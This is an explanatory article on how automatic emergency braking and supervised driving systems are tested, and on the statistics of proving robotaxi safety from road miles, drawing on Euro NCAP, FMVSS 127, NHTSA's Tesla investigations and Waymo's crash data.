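Automatic emergency braking is the driver-assistance function that outside organizations test most. It monitors the road ahead while a person drives, and brakes if a crash is close and the driver has done too little to avoid it. The event lasts a few seconds, so testers can stage it on a track with a dummy. Systems that steer and control speed for hours at a time are harder to test because their safety depends on what the driver is doing while they run.

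### One braking test from start to finish

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes tests with cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians as targets. In one of them, an adult dummy with moving legs walks into the road from the near side at 5 km/h. The test goes like this:

1. The manufacturer predicts the results. It gives a colour, from green (no collision) to red, for every combination of car speed (10 to 60 km/h) and point of impact across the car's front.
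2. Euro NCAP picks combinations at random for a laboratory to check, three from a basic range and two from a harder one. It leaves out those the manufacturer marked red.
3. Technicians prepare a new car. They run in the tyres and brakes, load the car to a set weight, and put any adjustable warning on its middle setting.
4. They check the track, which must be dry and almost level, with nothing nearby that could confuse the sensors.
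5. Robots steer the car and work the accelerator. They keep it within 5 centimetres of its path and no more than 1 km/h above the test speed, while a moving platform carries the dummy across.
6. Instruments record speed and position at least 100 times a second. If the car hits the dummy, the impact speed is its speed when the outline of its front meets an imaginary box around the dummy.
7. The run ends when the car stops, touches the dummy, or no longer has the dummy in its path.

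At 60 km/h, a car that avoids the dummy is rated green and earns full marks for that combination. A car that hits the dummy earns three-quarters of the marks if the impact is at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h, and none above that. The laboratory allows a difference of 2 km/h either way when it compares a result with the prediction. If the manufacturer offered no simulation to support its predictions, it keeps all its basic-range points when all three checks match the predictions, two-thirds when two match, and none when only one does.

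Each check is normally a single run. If the run falls short, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and both must succeed. A system that performs as predicted only half the time would therefore pass a check 62.5 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25). For release decisions, developers should treat mixed results as they would a flaky test in simulation.

### The braking sum

Suppose that the car approaches at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the software triggers them, and the car then slows at 9 m/s². It covers 4.2 metres during the delay and 10.7 metres while braking, about 15 metres in all. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time to collision (TTC) at which the software has to act:

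TTC = delay + speed / (2 × deceleration) = 0.3 + 13.9 / 18 = 1.07 s

The last column below shows what happens if the software is set to brake at 1.07 seconds in every case.

| Case | Distance needed | TTC needed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry road | 14.9 m | 1.07 s | None |
| 50 km/h, detection 0.2 s late | 17.7 m | 1.27 s | 25 km/h |
| 50 km/h, wet road (6 m/s²) | 20.2 m | 1.46 s | 29 km/h |
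| 50 km/h, wet road and late detection | 23.0 m | 1.66 s | 36 km/h |
| 80 km/h, dry road | 34.1 m | 1.53 s | 49 km/h |

The track tests in Euro NCAP and in the US standard described below use dry surfaces. Software that always assumes the road is dry when braking could therefore do very well in both and still hit a pedestrian at nearly 30 km/h in the rain.

The calculation also shows why the software has to predict a pedestrian's movement as well as detect the pedestrian. If the dummy is due to meet the middle of the car's front, it is still 1.5 metres from that point when the TTC is 1.07 seconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy is then about 0.6 metres outside the car's path. The software therefore has to brake hard for somebody who is not yet in the car's path and could still stop at the kerb.

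### Small variations and repeated runs

Near the limit, small differences in timing or speed can change the result. If the software acts a twentieth of a second late in the first case, the car hits the dummy at 13 km/h. If the car arrives at 51 km/h instead of 50, which the protocol permits, it hits at 7 km/h. A manufacturer that tuned its system to stop just in time could lose points through ordinary variation between runs.

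In *Simulations on Consumer Tests*, Block, Leschke and colleagues (2014), a team that included Volkswagen engineers, proposed using simulation to explore this variation. Drawing on Berger's virtual acceptance tests, they planned to recreate Euro NCAP's car-to-car tests, vary the conditions within the permitted tolerances, and find the worst score a car might get. Doing this on a track is slow because engineers have to install robots and prepare the ground. They also can't vary several conditions precisely at once there.

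The article explains why testing one member of an equivalence class isn't enough. A target straight ahead and one slightly to the side might seem to belong in the same class because the car brakes for both, but the sideways shift can change when the software triggers the brakes, and therefore the impact speed. The article describes work in progress and reports no simulation results. Its first sensor model had no noise, so early runs would have missed variation in detection.

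Repeated runs on a track show such variation. In 2022 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four popular models at a stationary dummy car, five times at each of two speeds. At 30 mph they avoided it in 17 of 20 runs, so most of the cars would have avoided it if each had been tested only once at that speed. At 40 mph they avoided it in only 6 of 20 runs.

### The European rating and the US standard

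In 2024, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a standard for emergency braking. The current text is in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| | European rating | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, with points for partial success | Mandatory from its compliance date; pass or fail |
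| Targets | Cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians | Cars and pedestrians |
| Stationary car ahead | Automatic braking tested to 50 km/h, warnings to 80 km/h | No contact up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Adult walking across the road | 10 to 60 km/h, day and night | 10 to 60 km/h, day and night |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10 to 60 km/h, day and night | 10 to 50 km/h, day only |
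| Crossing and oncoming cars | Yes | No |
| Needless braking | Manufacturer's dossier, with possible track tests | Two track tests |

The US standard is stricter in the situations it covers. Any contact is a failure, and the tester can choose any speed in the range, so a car cannot pass by performing well only at round-number speeds. Night tests take place in at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, with separate runs for dipped and full-beam headlights. The system must also respond to vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h and to pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, which are higher than the speeds at which testers check for contact. Euro NCAP covers more kinds of crash and gives manufacturers a reason to improve a system that already meets the minimum.

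Most manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The agency is still inviting comments, and the 2029 date stands until it adopts a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change has already happened. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the carmakers' trade association also challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

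NHTSA justifies the delay to its automatic emergency braking standard with preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. These results are a good reason to doubt that carmakers are ready, but they also show how much the standard could improve their cars. NHTSA originally estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a road-safety group called the move "an unnecessary delay" and pointed out that the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

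New cars would still have automatic braking despite the delay. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the US insurers' safety institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is about how well the braking has to work.

### Outside the fixed tests

A manufacturer that knows the target, speed and lighting in advance can tune its system to them. Independent tests that change one of these conditions often give much worse results. In AAA's 2022 tests, none of the four cars prevented a collision when another car crossed its path or when it turned left in front of an oncoming car. In AAA's 2019 tests, pedestrian detection was ineffective at night.

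A pedestrian's clothing can affect detection as much as light does. In January 2025 the insurers' institute published tests in which three cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph at night. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or a reflective jacket. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips, which help human drivers to see a pedestrian, seemed to make detection harder for the Honda and the Mazda. Tests with a standard dummy in ordinary clothes would not have revealed this. Roadworkers and police officers are among the people most likely to wear such strips.

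Crash records show a similar effect with less common targets. The institute found in 2023 that front crash prevention cut rear-end crashes with other cars by 53 per cent, but with motorcycles by only 41 per cent and with medium and heavy trucks by 38 per cent. These figures are better evidence of overall benefit than any track score because they come from real traffic, where weather, dirt and worn tyres also affect the results. They also confirm that systems tuned mainly on dummy cars help with other vehicles, though less.

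Euro NCAP now adds variations called robustness layers to its tests. A test might turn the target by up to 20 degrees, shorten the pedestrian's walk to the point of impact, or replace the robots with a relaxed human driver who looks at the dashboard screen or a phone. In one example from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the pedestrian walks at 8 km/h instead of 5. The laboratory randomly picks one variation per scenario, so manufacturers can't prepare for a single fixed test.

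The variations account for only 6 of the protocol's 60 points, however, and the laboratory doesn't routinely test those that affect perception. For rain, fog, low sun, dirty sensors and unusual clothing, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's road data. This is understandable, since a laboratory can't schedule fog, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the conditions in which detection is most likely to fail. A developer can fill part of the gap by repeating a few standard runs with a soaked track, a dirty windscreen and different clothes on the pedestrian dummy.

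### Braking for nothing

Collision tests don't penalise false braking, so it needs separate tests. FMVSS 127 has two. In the first, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a 2.4 by 3.7 metre steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover roadworks. Radar can mistake the plate's strong reflection for an obstacle. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. Under Euro NCAP, if a car cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h from 40 km/h or above, the manufacturer must instead supply a dossier showing that false alarms are rare in real driving.

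Two scenes are a very small sample of the things that might trigger the brakes, such as bridges, shadows, bins and people waiting at the kerb. If a system brakes needlessly just once every 100,000 kilometres, a million cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year will still do so 150,000 times a year. A test driver could easily cover 50,000 kilometres without seeing it happen.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 owners complained of unexpected braking. Such complaints help developers find triggers that nobody thought to test. Developers can also run the software in human-driven cars without letting it control them, record each time it would have braked, and check whether anything was in the way. They can then turn each confirmed trigger into a track or simulation test in which the software should not brake.

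Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. With the pedestrian 0.6 metres outside the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, waiting another 0.2 seconds would give the software more evidence that the person is going to cross, but the car would then hit them at 25 km/h instead of stopping in time. Testers should therefore run both sets of tests on the same software version with the same settings. Otherwise a team can pass the collision tests with a sensitive setting and the false-braking tests with a cautious one. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking as part of its proposed delay.

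### When the driver only supervises

Both sets of rules simulate the driver's reaction in a simple way. In some of Euro NCAP's tests of collision warnings, a robot brakes 1.2 seconds after the warning, at about 4 m/s². In the US tests with manual braking, the pedal moves one second after the warning. In the European version, a car travelling at 80 km/h without help from automatic braking can stop behind a stationary car only if the warning comes at least 4 seconds before it would hit. With the same warning, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to brake would hit the stationary car at nearly 60 km/h.

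A delay of that length is plausible when a system has been steering and controlling the speed. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. The average response took 2.7 seconds, but experiment averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, depending largely on how urgent the situation was and what the driver was doing. In Knauss and colleagues' study, testing specialists listed this change of responsibility among the main challenges of automation, and one warned that people might "use the system differently than expected".

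To test how well drivers take over, engineers can ask volunteers to use lane centring on a closed track or in a driving simulator, then switch it off on a gentle bend. At 100 km/h, on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that stops steering reaches the edge of a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.4 seconds and is 2 metres over the line after 2.7 seconds. Testers record when the driver looks up, when the driver's hands return to the wheel and how far the car strays. How far the car strays matters most, because a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly.

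Attention monitoring needs a separate test. A volunteer looks at a phone, closes their eyes, or faces the road with their hands in their lap, and the tester times the warnings. Differences in height, face and glasses can affect the monitor, just as differences between pedestrians can affect a detector, so the sample size is the number of people, not the number of runs. If 59 people each look away and the monitor warns all of them in time, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than one person in 20.

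Mode confusion means the driver is wrong about what the system is doing. It can happen when a small movement of the steering wheel switches off the automatic steering but leaves the speed control on. Testers can cause such a change during an ordinary drive and then ask the driver which functions are active, or wait to see whether the driver starts to steer. Engineers who know the system are poor subjects for this test.

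Misuse is the hardest to reproduce, because people behave well when someone is watching and may start to misuse a system only after weeks of smooth driving. In a small study from 2020, the insurers' institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers who drove a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. Testers would have missed most of this change in a one-hour session. They can at least try the known tricks, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel or covering the camera.

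Braking and monitoring tests can also overlap. Euro NCAP lets a car warn an attentive driver later and a distracted one earlier, which should reduce annoying alarms. If a manufacturer uses this option, the laboratory runs the braking tests with a driver the car classes as distracted or with the monitoring sensor covered. The car must also return to its normal setting within a second if the monitor stops working. Another part of the rating, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), includes a cut-out test, in which a large vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes a hazard it was hiding. Even an attentive driver would have no better view than the sensors, so the system can't rely on the driver to prevent a collision.

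### UN Regulation 171 and independent ratings

UN Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 in countries that use the UN rules. It covers systems that continuously steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings escalate, and the system eventually brings the car to a stop. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what a system can do. Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with tests on tracks and public roads.

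The five-second limit is a compromise. A shorter limit would catch more lapses, but it would also set off alarms when a driver checks a junction or a mirror, and drivers who hear too many alarms look for ways to silence them. However, a car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres in five seconds, more than enough to reach a stopped lorry. A system that meets the limit exactly therefore still has to handle most hazards by itself during that time, and testers should include a hazard that appears just after the driver looks away.

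The United States has no equivalent rule, but the insurers' institute began rating the safeguards in such systems in March 2024. It checked whether the systems monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly their alerts escalate, and whether they cannot be used when the driver's seat belt is unfastened. Of the first 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The ratings measure features rather than crashes, and nobody has yet shown how many crashes better-rated safeguards prevent. But they show that most of these systems lacked basic defences against known kinds of misuse.

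### The Tesla investigations

The largest public body of evidence on supervision comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, which it closed in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
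|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

The first group points to inattention and the last to mode confusion. In 59 of the 109 crashes that investigators could analyse in more detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for how much it allowed drivers to do. The investigation did not compare crash rates per mile, so it can't show whether Autopilot crashes more often than people driving unaided.

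Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In its recall report, the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. It has argued publicly that crashes are rarer with Autopilot on than off, although drivers use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

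In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of apparent traffic violations, such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla tells owners that the system needs their active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. This correctly describes a Level 2 system, but it doesn't show whether drivers can catch the system's errors in time. If a car waits at a red light and then sets off, the driver has perhaps a second to notice and brake. An acceptance test should stage that error with ordinary owners at the wheel and count how many stop the car before it enters the junction.

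## Working out how much road driving is enough

Track tests and simulations show how a car handles situations that testers chose. To learn how often it injures people in ordinary traffic, a developer has to count crashes over miles driven on public roads. Because serious crashes are rare, the developer first needs to know how many miles without one would make luck an unlikely explanation.

### Miles without a crash

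Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the Poisson distribution puts the chance of such a clean record at e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate that makes this chance 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

If a fleet drives 3 million miles without an injury, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its injury rate is one per million miles. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury.

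*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the multiplier for 95% confidence, by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

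The target changes with the human death rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, counts deaths differently, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months.

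| Human record | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, as in the RAND report | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2021, NHTSA | 1.38 | 217 million |
| 2025, NHTSA | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026, NHTSA | 1.02 | 294 million |
| First half of 2026, NSC | 1.12 | 268 million |

The 2025 figure is the best current target because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. A fleet with 250 million death-free miles would have beaten the 2021 human rate but not the 2025 rate.

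Developers also have to count the same thing for the fleet as for human drivers. Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, objected that the RAND report used deaths, although one crash can kill several people. The site counted 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. Using crashes would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure should count vehicles too, which raises the human rate. Waymo notes that police recorded 5.9 million US crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the first number would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

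### When some crashes happen

Testing takes much less driving when the crashes being compared are more common. Suppose human drivers have one crash of some kind per million miles and the automated system has half as many. After 12 million miles, the system should have had about six. The upper limit is now the crash rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of six or fewer crashes over that distance. The Poisson distribution puts this limit at 11.84 crashes in 12 million miles, or 0.99 per million, just below the human rate.

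Even a system that really is twice as safe has a 39 per cent chance of seven or more crashes. With seven, the limit would be 1.10 and the system would fail. A developer who wants an 80 per cent chance of passing should plan for about 19 million miles.

Deaths are about 90 times rarer than the crashes in this example, so the distances are about 90 times longer. A system with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles with six deaths to show that it is safer than people. Smaller improvements require more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a system 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving it and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance.

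Kalra and Paddock also mention an easier test, in which the system may be slightly worse than human drivers. By their formula, allowing it to be up to 20 per cent worse would cut the required distance from 11 billion miles to 2.8 billion. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace even the easier test would take 14 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, which is plainly still true for deaths.

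### Waymo's record at 271 million miles

The latest figures from Waymo (2026), announced on 24 September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. The company compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts every crash in which the Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault, except when the car was legally parked.

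| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, with the human benchmark rate taken as exact. The human record covers billions of miles, so chance should have little effect on that rate, but the intervals do not account for mistakes in the benchmark itself.

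The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with an injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
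| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Reductions are smallest in the crash types that a car can do least to avoid, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

The city figures show how much depends on the human benchmark:

| Area | Miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
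| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies between cities by a factor of less than two, while the human rate varies by a factor of more than three. San Francisco's 90 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how often people there crash, or on how police record those crashes.

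Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of the five areas, so the 3/n rule applies directly. In Los Angeles the upper limit is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin it is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta it is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the clean record there doesn't yet show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate.

### Company papers, insurers and independent analysts

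Waymo's website uses methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, the researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, split the crashes into eleven types and again found the largest reduction at junctions. Although peer reviewers check the methods, these are still a company's studies of its own product.

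The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims. Its first study, at 3.8 million miles, found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, at 25.3 million miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Claims are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. But Waymo researchers co-wrote the first study, so the claims work isn't independent of the company either.

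The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It uses the crash reports that NHTSA has required companies to file for automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the order mainly to find defects, and the data are hard to use for measuring crash rates. The institute's researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. Until 2025, companies even had to report a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park.

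That left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. They decided that 22 per cent would have been reported, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars driving without a human. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, which puts their rate of such crashes 68 per cent below the human rate. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than for humans, close to Waymo's own result.

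The two analyses disagree about San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes among the five areas but IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the smaller reduction. This is plausible, because human drivers would look safer than they are if police seldom recorded minor collisions. It is also a reason to give more weight to injuries and airbag deployments. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

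The institute judged the crash reports itself, but the mileage still came from Waymo. An error there would affect every one of these comparisons.

### Deaths, and the other operators

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counts there were fatal. (It leaves out any crash for which it has not yet obtained the police report.) The upper limit depends on how many were:

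| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo could show only that it matches the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways. A 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes makes fewer deaths very likely, since the same violent impacts cause both, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

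Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so even the ordinary crash rate is unknown for the others. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company. Human drivers in the study had about four such crashes per million miles. Ten crashes would be about a quarter of the human rate if the cars had driven 10 million miles, but about two and a half times that rate if they had driven 1 million.

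*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates that all US operators together had 9.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But it had to extrapolate the total mileage from Waymo's, using two widely differing estimates of Waymo's market share (49 and 68 per cent). The reporting rules also became less strict during 2025, so part of the fall may be due to fewer incidents being reported.

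Researchers without mileage data can still compare the share of crashes of each type, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless cars and human drivers. These shares are easy to misread. Rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers, although Waymo has half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile.

### How well the comparison holds up

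Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even light contact. Comparing all reports would therefore be unfair to Waymo, since 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed neither party's speed by more than 1 mph. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected, so under-reporting probably makes Waymo's advantage look too small for those outcomes.

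Differences in where and when cars drive are harder to account for. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the missing adjustment makes Waymo look worse if its cars drive more at night than other traffic does, and better if they drive less. Either way, the human injury rate would have to be 5.6 times too high for the whole reduction to disappear.

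This argument supports the comparison only where Waymo has driven. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The published results include no appreciable driving in snow and no freeway comparison, so they are very weak evidence about safety in either setting.

Streetsblog USA repeats the common complaint that the average driver is too low a standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The insurance study also uses a somewhat stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent cars with modern safety equipment. Waymo's property claims were still 86 per cent lower than theirs, and its injury claims were 90 per cent lower.

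Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and tiredness in 2.5 per cent. If the same shares applied to serious-injury crashes, and all the crashes involving those factors were removed but the miles driven stayed the same, human drivers would still have had roughly 27 such crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

Some of Waymo's advantage could come from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Crashes that deploy an airbag are a good check on this, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the Waymo. Those crashes fell by the same 82 per cent.

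Waymo leaves fault out of its comparison because it is a legal question. Counting crashes regardless of fault is the safer choice, since a car that keeps braking for no reason might cause many rear-end crashes without being blamed for any. The independent study found no sign of that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that automated cars ran into the back of others 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. The insurance claims, which depend on liability, support this finding. However, if a Waymo stops awkwardly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also omit untouched human-driven cars, so the comparison is even, but it misses the harm that both kinds of car cause in this way.

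The strongest objection seems to be that the 271 million miles mix many software releases, including fixes that followed Waymo's recalls. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes in each part. These points are true, and they support a claim about the service as a whole, but they give much weaker support to a claim about the latest release.

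Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, which would take almost four weeks at its recent pace of nearly 4 million miles a week. If the release doubled only the rate of serious injuries, detecting the increase would take more than 800 million miles. A company that frequently updates its software has to rely on tests before release to catch such a change.

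### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

During testing, a trained operator usually sits at the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the operator takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements are far more frequent than crashes, which makes miles per disengagement an appealing early measure of safety.

The rate at which operators take over depends on the operator as much as on the software. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. At the first, operators take over ten times, and eight of those takeovers prevent a crash. At the second, cautious operators take over 100 times and prevent one crash. The first company appears ten times better, although without those takeovers its software would have crashed eight times as often. It could lower its rate further by telling operators to wait longer or by testing on quiet roads, but neither would make the software safer.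 An operator who isn't watching also takes over less often, so the rate can look excellent until the car crashes, which is roughly what happened in Tempe.

The importance of an intervention depends on what the car would have done without it. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse this afterwards, and Waymo did so when it used simulated takeovers to look for gaps in its scenario set. This analysis produces a count of likely crashes, which is much more informative than a count of interventions. However, the count is only as good as the simulation, because developers have to model how other road users would have reacted.

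### Counting evidence from simulation

The 3/n rule treats the fleet as if nobody knew anything about it before the first mile. A developer who has run years of simulation knows a good deal, and Bayesian statistics gives a way to include it. In the simplest version, all crash rates are equally plausible at the start and the developer treats the simulations as equivalent to b death-free road miles. After n real miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit becomes

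3 / (b + n)

If the simulations count as 200 million miles of road driving, the developer needs only about 72 million real miles, instead of 272 million, to show that the software matches the human death rate of 2025.

The required road mileage then depends on b. A developer might simulate a billion miles of representative traffic without a death and count each as a fifth of a real mile, which gives the 200 million. If each counts as only a twentieth, b falls to 50 million and the fleet has to drive 222 million miles. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, but it can't determine this weight, which has to come from matched tests in simulation and on the road. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses a similar problem in insurance, where actuaries pricing cover for a driverless fleet in a new city have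 to decide how much weight to give experience from elsewhere.

A single weight also leaves out the most worrying possibility, that the simulator is accurate except for one fault it can't show. Suppose that simulation predicts 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The team is 90 per cent sure that this is right, but allows a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault raises the true rate to 5. After 50 million road miles without a death, the chance of the hidden fault falls to 1 per cent. A team that began with even odds would need 96 million miles to reach 1 per cent. If the fault raised the rate only to 2, the team that began 90 per cent sure would need 133 million. Simulation evidence reduces the road miles needed here only to the extent that the team's initial confidence in it was justified.

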